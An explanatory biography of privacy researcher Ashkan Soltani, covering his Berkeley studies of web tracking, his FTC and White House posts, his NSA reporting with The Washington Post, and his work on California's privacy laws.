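# Ashkan Soltani: privacy researcher, FTC technologist and first head of California's privacy agency

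## Measuring hidden web tracking at Berkeley, 2009–2012

Ashkan Soltani is an American technologist who first became known for measuring how websites track their visitors. Soltani did this work at the University of California, Berkeley, with other students and, from the summer of 2009, with the law lecturer Chris Jay Hoofnagle. Soltani later helped newspapers report on advertisers and the National Security Agency, and worked for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. From October 2021 to January 2025, Soltani was the first executive director of California's privacy agency.

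### Cookies, trackers, and notice and choice

A cookie, or HTTP cookie, is a small text file that a website stores in the browser, often containing a unique number. The browser sends the number back on the next visit, so the site recognizes the visitor. Cookies allow tracking across the web when a page also loads material from another company. Princeton CITP's *If You're Going to Track Me, Please Use Cookies* gives the example of two sites, A.com and B.com, that both carry banners from AdService.com. The browser receives a cookie from AdService.com when the user visits A.com and returns it when the user visits B.com, so AdService.com can link the two visits.

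A third-party tracker of this kind can use a "web bug", usually an invisible one-by-one-pixel image, instead of an advertisement. Gomez, Pinnick and Soltani explained in *KnowPrivacy* (2009) that fetching the image can give the tracker the visitor's IP address, the address of the page, the time, the type of browser and the value of any cookie the tracker set earlier.

In 2009, the American approach to online tracking was "notice and choice". Companies disclosed their practices in privacy policies, and users who objected could opt out or go elsewhere. Federal law covered only particular sectors, and the FTC mostly held companies to the promises they had made. The approach assumed that people read the policies, that they understood them, that other sites offered better terms, and that users who refused tracking could prevent it. There was already evidence against the first two assumptions.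 By one 2008 estimate, reading the policy of every site a person visited would take about 200 hours a year, and in surveys more than half of Americans wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their data.

### KnowPrivacy

Soltani wrote *KnowPrivacy* with Joshua Gomez and Travis Pinnick as a master's project, and they released it on June 1, 2009. *KnowPrivacy* compared what users expected with what sites did. The three students gathered opinion surveys, newspaper stories and five years of complaints to the FTC and other bodies to learn what users expected. To examine the sites' practices, they coded the privacy policies of the 50 most visited US sites, looked up the companies affiliated with each site's owner, and counted web bugs.

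The counts came from Ghostery, a Firefox add-on that recognizes web bugs by their code. Between 30,000 and 45,000 of its users had agreed to report what it found, and in March 2009 their reports covered 393,829 domains. A Google tracker turned up on 348,059 of them, or 88 percent, and on 92 of the 100 most popular sites. Ghostery logged a domain only if it detected a web bug there, so the 88 percent is Google's share of domains with a known tracker, and its share of the whole web must have been lower. This limitation doesn't affect the top-100 figure. Gomez and colleagues said Google could pool the data from its five tracking services, but didn't claim that it did.

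Of the 50 privacy policies, 36 acknowledged third-party tracking and 29 denied sharing data with unrelated third parties, so at least 15 must have contained both statements. Companies could defend this on the technicality that a tracker collects the data directly, so the site never hands anything over. All 36 policies that acknowledged tracking also excluded the trackers' conduct from their coverage. One site's chief privacy officer told the students that the company regarded DoubleClick, Google's ad-serving business, as a "marketing partner" and therefore not as a third party.

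Nearly all the policies also allowed sharing data with affiliates. The students asked the sites who those affiliates were and got 14 replies, none of which included a list. Corporate records showed a median of 93 subsidiaries per parent company.

Microsoft's director of privacy strategy objected that yes-or-no coding oversimplified policies that were full of conditions, and could mislead. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it also weakens the case for notice and choice, because no reader can make an informed choice if the true answer to "do you share my data?" depends on conditions that the policy leaves out. The students called the paired statements contradictory and likely to confuse a reasonable consumer, but did not say the statements met the legal standard for deception.

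### Flash cookies and respawning

*KnowPrivacy* mentioned Flash cookies only in passing. Two months later, *Flash Cookies and Privacy* (2009) focused on them. Soltani wrote it with Hoofnagle and three undergraduates from a Berkeley summer program, Shannon Canty, Quentin Mayo and Lauren Thomas.

A Flash cookie is data that Adobe's Flash Player, a plug-in then common for web video, stored outside the browser. It had innocent uses, such as remembering a viewer's volume setting. It could hold 100 kilobytes by default, compared with 4 for an ordinary cookie. It had no expiry date, and every browser on the computer could access it. Clearing the browser's cookies did not delete it, and private browsing modes did not block it. Advertisers had reason to want this persistence, since studies had found that over 30 percent of users deleted cookies every month, which made one returning visitor look like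 several new ones. In 2005, the advertising company United Virtualities openly promoted a Flash-based backup for cookies that users erased.

In July 2009 the team visited the 100 most popular US sites, as ranked by Quantcast, a traffic-measurement firm that also appeared in the study's results. A researcher browsed about ten pages on each site without logging in, and a small program deleted all stored data before the next visit. The team found 281 Flash cookies across 54 sites. The most common name was "volume", with 21 instances, followed by "userid", with 20. On 31 sites at least one Flash cookie held the same value as an ordinary cookie, and in most of those cases an outside advertising company had set both.

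A matching value meant that a Flash cookie could serve as a backup, but it didn't prove that anyone used it as one, so the team ran a separate test. A researcher started with a clean Safari browser, visited a site and let it set both kinds of cookie. The researcher then deleted the ordinary cookies, cleared the cache (the browser's store of saved page files) and restarted the browser, but kept the Flash cookies. A site that had lost track of the visitor would assign a new number on the next visit, but on some sites the old number came back, copied from the Flash cookie. The team called this "respawning", a term from video games. On the video site Hulu, a Quantcast Flash cookie restored Quantcast's deleted cookie, and the firm Clearspring did the same for cookies belonging to AOL, MapQuest and Answers.com. The paper names six such sites, far fewer than the 31 with matching values.

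The study found problems with both notice and choice. Only 4 of the 100 sites' privacy policies mentioned Flash as a tracking method. The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, offered an opt-out that was itself a cookie. The team opted out of Quantcast and found that the Flash cookies kept working. When the team then deleted the browser's cookies, Flash restored the tracking cookie but not the opt-out, so a person who cleared their cookies after opting out would be tracked again and no longer have an opt-out. The team tested only Quantcast, so the result doesn't show how the group's other members behaved.

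### The ETag case

*Flash Cookies and Privacy II* (Ayenson, Wambach et al., 2011) repeated the survey two years later. Mika Ayenson and Dietrich Wambach, both undergraduates, did the work under the supervision of Soltani, Hoofnagle and Nathan Good. They found respawning on two sites, Hulu and Fox News. Hulu now had its own respawning code, a function that restored the visitor's cookie from the Flash copy if the cookie was missing.

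Hulu also used KISSmetrics, an analytics firm that measured traffic for many sites, and here the students found a method that didn't need cookies at all. Browsers save copies of files so that pages load faster. A server can attach a label to such a file, called an ETag, to mark its version. When the browser needs the file again it sends the label back, in effect asking whether its copy is still current. Normally everyone with the same version has the same label. KISSmetrics gave each visitor a different one. Soltani, in a technical addendum to *Flash Cookies and Privacy II*, demonstrated the result with every cookie blocked and private browsing switched on:

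1. The visitor opens the news site Gigaom, a KISSmetrics customer. The page tells the browser to fetch a tiny script from a KISSmetrics server.
2. The server generates a random value, writes it into the script and sends the same value as the script's ETag. It tries to set a cookie too, which the browser refuses.
3. The browser saves the script and its label, under an expiry date in December 2038.
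4. The visitor moves on to Spotify, another customer. Spotify's page calls for the same script at the same address, so the browser sends the label back.
5. The server can match the label to the earlier visit. The request also carries the address of the page that called for the script, which tells the server where the visitor is now.

If a visitor allowed cookies and later deleted them, the saved value could restore the cookie. The only defense within the browser was to clear the cache after every site. Few sites appeared to use the method. A Stanford crawl of the 10,000 most popular sites, from the week before the paper appeared, found the KISSmetrics script on 31, and on all 31 the label matched the cookie. Another Stanford report that August found that Microsoft also used ETags in a similar way, according to Hunton's *Online Tracking Practices Face Increasing Scrutiny*, and Microsoft disabled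 the code.

KISSmetrics immediately stopped using ETags, added an opt-out and began to honor browsers' do-not-track signals, but its founder, Hiten Shah, denied that the firm followed people from site to site. "This has never occurred," he wrote in a reply quoted in Research Live's *Kissmetrics chief says tracking lawsuits are ‘meritless’*. Shah said that all customers shared one script address to save bandwidth, and that the shared identifier was a side effect. He said the company's software instantly translated that identifier into a different one for each customer and kept each customer's data in a separate database.

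Soltani answered that translating the identifier inside the company came too late to settle the matter, because the identifier had already traveled in the web address of each request, along with the name of the site the visitor was on. Servers ordinarily log such requests, so unless KISSmetrics deleted or shortened its logs immediately, it probably had a cross-site history. Soltani conceded that he could not see the firm's internal systems and invited it to explain. Shah's databases also could not stop Hulu, Spotify and the data provider Spokeo from matching their records without KISSmetrics' involvement, since all three held the same number for the same person.

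Evidence from outside the company established what the design made possible, but it could not show what the company did with its data. Shah's reply about shared identifiers did not address the original complaint, that the code restored cookies people had deleted.

### How well the findings hold up

The 2009 paper calls itself a pilot study, and its authors warned that a different visitor on a different day would meet other advertisements and so other cookies. An independent check came from Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2010 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor looked at the top 100 sites and 500 random ones, and reported the results in *A Survey of the Use of Adobe Flash Local Shared Objects* (2011). They found respawning on two of the top 100 and on none of the 500. Adobe paid for part of the work, as MediaPost's *Have Web Sites Cut Back On Flash Cookies?* noted. Hoofnagle, Soltani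 and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Advertising*, a law review article, compared the three surveys:

| Top 100 sites | July 2009 | July 2010 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with Flash cookies | 54 | 20 | 37 |
| Sites with respawning | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Flash cookies in total | 281 | not reported | 100 |
| Ordinary cookies in total | 3,602 | not reported | 5,675 |
| Pages visited on each site | home page and about ten more | home page only, several times | home page and ten more |

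McDonald and Cranor never clicked past the home page (last row), and they described their count of Flash cookies as a lower bound, so the apparent rebound from 20 sites to 37 may come entirely from the change of method. The two Berkeley surveys are the better comparison, and they also show a clear fall. Respawning with Flash was uncommon in 2009 and rarer by 2011. It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the publicity, though Quantcast contacted Hoofnagle and Soltani almost immediately after the first paper and changed its service.

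Tracking as a whole increased. The number of ordinary cookies rose by more than half to 5,675, of which third parties set 4,915. Google had at least one cookie on 97 of the 100 sites. Seventeen sites had begun to use HTML5 local storage, a newer way to store data in the browser, and on seven of them the stored values matched those in cookies.

Hoofnagle and colleagues also criticized their own first paper. It had focused on respawning and neglected a simpler problem that McDonald and Cranor highlighted, which is that a Flash cookie with a unique number can track a person without restoring deleted cookies. They had also chosen the name "Flash cookie" to help policymakers, but it let others argue that it was just another cookie.

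### The lawsuits

Class actions over Flash cookies followed in 2010 against the advertising companies Quantcast, Clearspring and VideoEgg, and media companies including Hulu, MTV and ESPN. Press accounts differ on the settlement amounts, so the figures here are from the court's *Notice of Pendency of Class Actions and Proposed Settlement* (U.S. District Court, Central District of California, 2011). Quantcast and Clearspring were to pay $2.4 million together and VideoEgg $825,000, for a total of $3.225 million. Up to $806,250 of that was for the lawyers and up to $1,500 for each of ten named plaintiffs. The court approved the settlement in June 2011. McGinty (2011) pointed out in *Court Approves Settlement of Flash Cookie Class Action* that the millions of other class members received nothing.

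Most of the settlement money went to nonprofit groups and universities. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers had measured the practice, got $250,000 each, according to MediaPost's *Researchers, Advocates Split $2M In Flash Cookie Settlement*. Soltani said that he took no money connected with the suits and that the National Science Foundation's research program was the only sponsor of the 2011 study.

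The three advertising companies promised not to respawn cookies. The media companies agreed to disclose any Flash cookies they used and to ask the industry to change its rules, but they did not promise that their own code wouldn't respawn cookies. These terms did not rule out what the students found on Hulu a few weeks later.

The KISSmetrics litigation was smaller. The first suit was filed independently of the 2011 report, earlier on the day it was published, according to MediaPost's *KISSmetrics 'Blindsided' By Privacy Complaints About New Tracking Technology*. The firm eventually paid about $500,000 to the lawyers and $2,500 to each of two plaintiffs, according to MediaPost's *KISSmetrics Finalizes Supercookies Settlement*. It also agreed not to use ETags or similar devices without giving users notice and a choice.

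None of these settlements established that respawning was illegal. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and VideoEgg convinced the plaintiffs that it had good grounds for saying it had never used Flash cookies in the disputed way. In a similar case, Amazon twice got major claims dismissed before settling on undisclosed terms, according to Inside Privacy's *Amazon Settles Flash Cookie Lawsuit*.

### "The Offer You Cannot Refuse"

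*Behavioral Advertising: The Offer You Cannot Refuse* used the measurements to make an argument about law. Critics said do-not-track proposals were paternalistic because they treat people as unable to judge targeted marketing for themselves. Hoofnagle and colleagues replied that such a rule leaves everyone free to accept tracking and only makes refusal effective. Their model was the national Do Not Call Registry, which let people opt out once and bound all telemarketers to that choice. Before it existed, Americans had to opt out of sales calls one company at a time, and telemarketers found ways around the gadgets people bought to block them.

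They argued that online, companies were the ones overriding people's decisions. Their examples included respawning and the ETag. Cranor's group had found thousands of sites posting invalid machine-readable privacy policies, which got their cookies past Internet Explorer's default block. Jonathan Mayer of Stanford had found that Google got past a similar block in Apple's Safari browser by opening an invisible page and simulating a click on it. The authors also responded to the idea that people protect themselves by sharing more with the sites they trust. Someone might give Hulu a throwaway email address and the shop Etsy a real one, but with a shared identifier Hulu could obtain the real address from Etsy. The authors showed that this was possible but had no evidence that any site had done it.

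The article goes beyond its evidence when it claims that advertisers "do not think consumers are competent to decide" to reject tracking. A financial motive is enough to explain the behavior, since deleted cookies distort visitor counts and hurt advertising sales. But the case for a rule doesn't depend on the motive, because a person has no choice if a company ignores their refusal.

Defenders of self-regulation could better argue that exposure worked, since Quantcast changed its practices soon after the first paper and KISSmetrics did so within days of the second. But each correction came only after outsiders analyzed the code, and Hulu was respawning cookies again, with its own software, after settling a lawsuit over the practice.

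The proposed remedies were modest. One was a ban on respawning and other technical ways around a user's decision, whatever type of file they used. Sites could still turn away visitors who refused tracking, but would have to tell them so. Another was a notice, shown when a person left a form field blank, that the site might buy the missing information from a data broker.

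## Newspaper investigations and federal posts, 2010–2016

### Staff technologist at the FTC

In 2010, the year after the first Flash cookie study, Soltani joined the FTC's Division of Privacy and Identity Protection as a staff technologist. He had left by March 16, 2011, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had held the post "last year" and introduced himself as an independent researcher (*Testimony of Ashkan Soltani*, 2011). Georgetown Law's biography gives only 2010 for the job, while *Federal Trade Commission Appoints Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist*, the Benton Institute's copy of a later FTC announcement, gives 2010 to 2011.

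Descriptions of Soltani's role in the investigations have grown over time. In 2011 he mentioned investigations of internet technology and consumer privacy without naming a company. Georgetown Law later credited him with "helping to lead" investigations of Google, Facebook, Twitter, HTC and PulsePoint. In a recent biography, *Ashkan Soltani*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says he "led technical investigations" into Google, Facebook and Twitter.

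At least one company on Georgetown's list, the advertising firm PulsePoint, was not part of Soltani's FTC work. PulsePoint was formed in a 2011 merger, and New Jersey brought the case against it, which covered ads served up to February 2012. Soltani helped the state's attorney general build the case, according to MediaPost's *Web Privacy Expert Soltani Exits White House*, and PulsePoint paid $1 million. Soltani was also not the only technologist on the other cases. Chris Soghoian, whom the FTC had hired in 2009, worked on Twitter and Facebook too, according to Threatpost's *FTC Hires Privacy Researcher Ashkan Soltani as Chief Technologist*. Soltani clearly had a part in these investigations, but none of the accounts identifies a particular finding as his.

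### "What They Know"

*KnowPrivacy* also led to newspaper work. Julia Angwin, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, asked Soltani to do similar research for an article on online tracking. *The Web's New Gold Mine* (Angwin, 2010) appeared at the end of July 2010 and opened a series called "What They Know" that ran for more than two years. It isn't clear how Soltani fitted this work around his FTC job that year.

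The *Journal* tested the 50 most popular US sites, which accounted for about 40 percent of the pages Americans viewed. Its team visited them on a test computer, then examined the files and programs the sites had placed on it. The team counted ordinary cookies, Flash cookies and "beacons", the paper's term for web bugs. Some beacons were small programs that could record what a visitor typed or where the mouse moved.

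The 50 sites left 3,180 files, an average of 64 each. Twelve sites left more than 100 each, and Wikipedia left none. Nearly a third of the files did harmless jobs such as remembering a password, so the average overstates the tracking somewhat. The other 2,224 files, about 44 per site, came from 131 companies, many of them in the tracking business.

Dictionary.com left the most files, 234, and all but 11 came from tracking companies. It worked with many advertising networks, and each added its own trackers. After the *Journal* called, the site cut the number of networks and expanded its privacy policy. Comcast.net left 55 Flash cookies that its owner, Comcast, didn't know about. Comcast traced them to a free slideshow of celebrity photos from Clearspring, one of the firms in the Berkeley study. Clearspring said the cookies were a mistake.

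The Berkeley studies had shown how companies recognized a visitor, and Angwin's reporting showed how they sold the data. The data exchange BlueKai sold 50 million pieces of information about people's browsing every day, some for a tenth of a cent. One file on Microsoft's MSN.com predicted the visitor's age, ZIP code and gender, and estimated income and marital status. The companies' main defense was that they identified people only by number. *Sites Feed Personal Details To New Tracking Industry* (Angwin and McGinty, 2010) reported that Google, Microsoft and Quantcast said they did not track individuals by name and that users could opt out.

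Soltani was a consultant on the series, and the *Journal*'s reporters wrote the articles. Soltani, in *Wall Street Journal's "What They Know" Series*, described building software that crawled the web for trackers and recorded how often they appeared. With David Campbell of the security firm Electric Alchemy, he also developed a way to detect personal data leaking from phones. Two of the later tests had striking results:

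- Fifty sites popular with children and teenagers placed 4,123 tracking files, about 30 percent more than the 50 most popular sites overall.
- Of 101 smartphone apps, 56 sent the phone's unique ID number to other companies without the user's awareness or consent, and 47 transmitted its location.

Soltani's account is less reliable on who discovered what. He says he discovered in 2012 that Google had bypassed the cookie block in Apple's Safari browser, but *Behavioral Advertising*, which he co-wrote that year, credited Jonathan Mayer of Stanford with the discovery.

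The series made the *Journal*'s staff a finalist for the 2012 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting (IAPP, *Data Collection Coverage Gets Pulitzer Nod*, 2012). The prize went to David Kocieniewski for a series on tax avoidance.

### Testimony to the Senate

Soltani presented this evidence to two Senate committees in 2011, speaking in a personal capacity. At the Commerce Committee's March hearing, which was about the web, he began by explaining how third-party trackers link a person's visits to different sites.

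He then told the committee that every major browser could block third-party cookies, but three of the four still let companies read any cookie they had set earlier, for example when the user visited their site. That gave well-known companies an advantage over obscure ones. Over the previous year Soltani had also confirmed several tracking methods that users could hardly control, including fingerprinting, which recognizes a browser by its combination of settings. He said browser makers, and so their users, were losing a game of "privacy Whac-a-Mole".

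The advertising industry had begun putting explanatory notices inside ads. Soltani cited a firm that ran the program and had found that people clicked on 0.004 percent of the notices, and that about 3 percent of those who clicked opted out. That is roughly one opt-out per 800,000 ads. Because one person sees thousands of ads, counting ads instead of people makes the notices look even less effective than they were. Soltani acknowledged that the program was new, and he also discussed the proposals for a Do Not Track rule.

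In May he testified before a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy. His statement, also titled *Testimony of Ashkan Soltani* (2011), described how phones find their location. A phone can use GPS satellites or nearby cell towers. It can also send a list of the Wi-Fi networks around it to a company such as Google or Apple, which looks them up in a database of known positions. The company then knows where the phone is and can use the list to improve its database.

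Apple had told two congressmen in 2010 that it collected this data only if location services were on. In April 2011 the *Journal* reported that iPhones kept sending it after users had turned location services off. Two other researchers found up to a year of past locations in a file on the iPhone, with a poorly protected copy on any computer used for backups. Apple announced a fix that did not cover older phones.

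Companies replied that the data described network equipment, which might be many miles away, and that it was anonymous. Soltani tested the first claim from a bench in the lobby of a Senate office building. GPS located him to within 20 meters and Google's Wi-Fi database to within 36. He disputed the second claim by arguing that a phone's location shows where its owner sleeps at night and works on weekdays, which is often enough to identify the owner. He asked for clearer disclosures (some of them mandatory), better security, and permissions that users could grant one at a time. In 2011, players of the game Ninjump had to give it their location, which it sent to an advertising company.

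### The NSA stories

In 2013 Soltani turned from studying corporate tracking to studying government surveillance. *The Washington Post* had received classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Barton Gellman led the reporting, and Soltani worked as an in-house technical consultant. They shared the byline on three major stories that autumn and winter.

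The first appeared on October 14 and described how the NSA collected e-mail address books and instant-messaging "buddy lists" in bulk as they crossed the internet. Statewatch's *NSA collects millions of e-mail address books globally* quotes the figures for a single day in 2012. Yahoo accounted for 444,743 of the address books, Hotmail for 105,068, Facebook for 82,857 and Gmail for 33,697, while other services made up the remaining 22,881. An NSA presentation described this daily intake as typical, and at that rate the agency would collect more than 250 million a year. The NSA could collect the same person's list more than once, so that total isn't a count of people. Many of the lists belonged to Americans. According to AlterNet (2013), the surveillance court did not have to approve the program because the NSA collected the data outside the United States.

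Yahoo's numbers may have been so high because it did not encrypt users' connections by default. When the *Post* asked about this, Yahoo said it would encrypt all its e-mail connections starting in January, as The Day's *NSA collects email address books* reported. Facebook denied knowing about or helping with the collection. A government spokesman said the agency sought intelligence on valid targets, according to Fox News.

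At the end of October, Gellman and Soltani reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from the private cables that linked Yahoo's and Google's data centers abroad. Google already encrypted traffic between users and its servers by default, but much of the traffic between its data centers was then unencrypted. A hand-drawn sketch in the documents marked the point where Google's encryption ended. In one 30-day period, the NSA sent more than 181 million new records from this program to its headquarters. The agency already had a legal route to these companies' data, through orders under a program that the surveillance court supervised. The NSA denied that it collected data abroad to get around the limits of US law.

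The third story, on December 4, reported that the NSA was gathering nearly five billion records a day on the locations of cellphones around the world, largely by tapping the cables that connect mobile networks. Its analysts could look for a target's unknown associates by searching the records for phones that had traveled with the target's phone. Officials said that no agency was intentionally collecting such data in bulk on phones inside the United States. Their statement did not cover Americans who took their phones abroad, whose records the NSA also collected.

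Soltani's contribution is hard to separate from Gellman's. Gellman later wrote that Soltani had made the stories better and fairer, had made the newsroom's handling of the documents much more secure, and had not leaked anything himself.

In April 2014 the Pulitzer board gave the Public Service prize to the *Post* and *The Guardian*'s US site, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *2014 Pulitzer Prizes* (2014). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Washington Post wins two Pulitzers* (2014) reported that the *Post*'s team had 28 journalists. Soltani shared in the newspaper's award but did not win a Pulitzer individually.

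### "Tiny Constables" and the cost of following someone

The phone story described tracking so cheap that a government could use it on people it had no reason to suspect. A month later, in January 2014, Soltani and the lawyer Kevin Bankston proposed a way for courts to take cost into account. Soltani (2014) recalled in *The Cost of Surveillance* that a congressman had prompted the idea by asking at a hearing how GPS tracking differed from following someone down the street.

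*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) began from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also said that long-term monitoring of a person's public movements could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1980s the Court had allowed police to follow cars on public roads with radio beepers. Justice Samuel Alito explained the difference largely by cost. Four weeks of constant surveillance used to take a large team, so police rarely did it. The paper's title comes from Alito's joke that an eighteenth-century equivalent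 would have needed a very tiny constable hiding in the coach.

Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated them. They assumed that federal agents were secretly following a car, and left out the price of equipment and the time spent studying the results. An FBI agent's pay and benefits came to about $131,000 a year for 2,600 hours, or $50 an hour. A car cost about $5 an hour to run. Agents use five cars, with one agent each, to follow a suspect without being noticed, so the total was 5 × $50 + 5 × $5 = $275 an hour.

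Two agents in one car can follow a car fitted with a beeper from a few miles away for $105 an hour, plus $200 for four hours of work to fit and remove the device. A GPS device requires the same $200 of labor and a $40 monthly fee, but nobody has to follow the car, so the total is $240 whether the tracking lasts a day or four weeks. The estimates for phones use the prices that carriers charged the police in 2009.

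| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| One car with two agents and a beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone, through AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone, through Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

From these figures they drew the rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. The rule fits the Court's decisions, since over 28 days using a beeper is only about two and a half times cheaper than using five cars, while GPS is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper.

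Bankston and Soltani conceded that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary, but thought judges could at least apply it consistently. They also expected critics to say they were treating efficient policing as unconstitutional. They replied that police should become more efficient, but that a sudden and very large gain in power needs new legal limits to match.

The rule works less well for short periods and gradual change. Over one day, GPS is only about 11 times cheaper than a beeper, and another 45 minutes of labor on the GPS device would bring the ratio below ten. Over half a day, the ratio is about six. This may fit Alito's acceptance of short-term tracking, but it makes the line less clear than the paper suggested. The rule also compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, so two new techniques in a row, each five times cheaper than the last, would cut the cost 25-fold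 without triggering it.

The Stingray, a device that imitates a cell tower to locate phones, is another awkward case. It costs $105 an hour to operate, so by this test police could use it in public without violating an expectation of privacy. But it picks up all the phones nearby, so the cost per phone could be far lower. Soltani and his co-author did say that any mass surveillance would trigger the rule, because the cost of each extra target approaches zero.

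### Chief Technologist

The FTC named Soltani its Chief Technologist on October 21, 2014, and he started in November, succeeding Latanya Sweeney of Harvard. His website wrongly dates the appointment to 2015, since he wrote in *Tech at FTC* on December 2, 2014, that he was already in the post (Soltani, 2014).

The Chief Technologist advises the commissioners and does not decide cases. Soltani set out three priorities for the FTC. The first was to hire more technologists and have them work more closely with its lawyers, and the second was to improve data security. The third was to get better at measuring whether companies' algorithms treated some groups worse than others, so that consumers would have the same rights online as offline.

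In 2015 Soltani helped the FTC set up the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which combined the first and third of these aims. It replaced a smaller unit that had focused on mobile phones. The new office did research and provided technical help to investigators across the FTC's consumer protection work, including privacy, data security, connected devices and algorithms. In effect, it gave the agency its own staff to run the kind of tests that Soltani had run for the *Journal*.

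In December 2015 the FTC announced that Lorrie Cranor would take over from Soltani in January. Chairwoman Edith Ramirez thanked him in the announcement for his work on enforcement and policy and for attracting technologists to the agency (FTC, 2015). Cranor had co-written the 2010 survey that checked the Berkeley team's Flash cookie findings.

### The White House and the refused clearance

Soltani moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on December 16, 2015, as a senior adviser to Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. Aaron Boyd of *Federal Times* described the job as advising on the ethics of privacy and big data and encouraging technologists to enter public service. The job was formally a detail, a temporary assignment during which Soltani remained an FTC employee.

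Soltani's White House detail lasted about six weeks. On January 29, 2016, he announced on Twitter that the White House personnel security office had refused him the clearance he needed to stay. Boyd attributed this to a failed background check, but the letter from Soltani that Boyd quoted doesn't support that. Soltani wrote that he had passed the drug screening, that the FBI's background check was still under way, and that nobody had questioned his integrity or the quality of his work. He declined to guess why he had been refused. The White House office said only that the detail had ended, according to Nextgov's *Soltani exits White House after clearance denial*.

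Most of those who guessed at the reason pointed to the Snowden stories. Soghoian, by then at the American Civil Liberties Union, suspected that the NSA had not forgiven Soltani for them. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, stated the connection as fact without evidence. It also asked two former officials for comment, both of whom had criticized the FTC for hiring Soltani in 2014. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, was not surprised and said that "actions matter and have consequences". Stewart Baker, once the NSA's general counsel, would not make the connection and said, "It could be anything."

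The Snowden explanation is plausible, but nobody who took part in the decision has confirmed it. The FTC had hired Soltani despite the same stories, though it declined to explain how he had passed its own background investigation. Within days his website described him as an independent researcher again.

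## Writing California's privacy law and building its agency, 2016–2025

### The ballot initiative that became the CCPA

Soltani's next large project was a state law. In California, anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, and from 2016 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, prepared a consumer privacy initiative. He had been startled to learn from a software engineer at a cocktail party how much personal information companies collected and sold. Gathering the signatures cost him $3.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law*.

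Two friends ran the campaign with Mactaggart. One of them, the lawyer and former CIA analyst Mary Stone Ross, did most of the first drafting, with advice from Chris Hoofnagle, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Soltani joined later and described his part to Julia Angwin in The Markup's *Tech on the Ballot* (2020). Mactaggart had already submitted a first draft to the state's attorney general when several people noticed technical problems with how it would work in practice. The rules allowed three weeks for revisions, and Mactaggart asked Soltani to fix what he could. Soltani remembered making edits in a national park and said he was "pretty limited" in what he could change.

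Kelley Drye's *Soltani Appointed as Inaugural California Privacy Protection Agency Executive Director* calls him one of the architects of the CCPA and of the 2020 measure that expanded it. His own account of his work on the CCPA suggests a smaller role, closer to a technical editor's, and he did not tell Angwin which provisions he had changed.

The initiative qualified for the November 2018 ballot, but Californians never voted on it. Companies worried most about a provision that would have let people sue for $1,000 per violation. An industry committee raised more than $2 million to fight the initiative, and two legislators, Bob Hertzberg and Ed Chau, negotiated a bill to replace it. Mactaggart's side accepted that people could sue only over data breaches and that the attorney general would enforce the rest. The legislature passed the bill unanimously on June 28, 2018, hours before the deadline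 for withdrawing the initiative, and the governor signed it the same day.

The CCPA took effect in January 2020. It let Californians see the data a business held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. It covered businesses that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, made at least half their revenue from selling data, or held data on 50,000 people, households or devices. A business had 30 days to correct a violation before it faced a penalty.

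Ross thought the campaign had given up too much, but the other two organizers outvoted her. She told IAPP that most companies shared data for other companies' commercial purposes, which the initiative had counted as a sale and the new law did not. She also worried that the campaign had lost its leverage. Hoofnagle explained that legislators can change their own law much more easily than an initiative passed by voters, which takes two-thirds of both houses to change. By August, more than 30 industry groups had asked for changes.

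Privacy advocates were unhappy too. Mactaggart had publicly thanked Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California for helping to shape the bill. That night, Ozer said the law "utterly fails" to provide the protections the public deserved, according to IAPP.

### Proposition 24

In 2019 Mactaggart brought Soltani back to help deal with the amendments that companies wanted. Some passed, including exemptions for insurers and the car industry. Soltani told Angwin that the most worrying amendment was a tiny change that a very large technology company, which he did not name, nearly got through without the advocates noticing. It looked reasonable, but it would have exempted companies that both run their own sites (as first parties) and track people on other companies' sites (as third parties).

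The legislature finished its 2019 session without making broad changes to the CCPA, so Mactaggart was responding mainly to the threat that future changes would weaken it. He told the Los Angeles Times that he returned to the ballot because he wanted "a new high-water mark that can't be undone."

Voters passed Proposition 24 in November 2020, and most of it took effect in January 2023. People gained the right to correct inaccurate data and to limit how businesses use sensitive information such as their race, religion or precise location. The right to forbid sales also covered sharing data for targeted advertising, which dealt with much of Ross's complaint. Businesses could collect only what they reasonably needed, and they lost their guaranteed 30 days to correct violations. But the measure exempted some smaller businesses by raising the 50,000 threshold to 100,000 people or households. It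 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). Legislators can still amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy.

Soltani defended the measure on economic grounds, telling Angwin that privacy is a market failure like the environmental problems of 20 or 30 years earlier. He said companies mine a collective resource that individuals have little knowledge of or control over, and that the market does not price it properly. Both laws let a business charge people who refuse to have their data sold, but no more than it earns from the data. The business must therefore calculate what a user's data is worth and make the calculation available to the attorney general. Soltani compared this to making companies declare the price of the trees they cut down.

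The comparison works better for knowledge and control than for price. What a company earns from someone's data is like the value of timber to a logger. An environmental economist would also want to know what losing the forest costs everyone else, and neither law requires anyone to calculate the equivalent cost for personal data.

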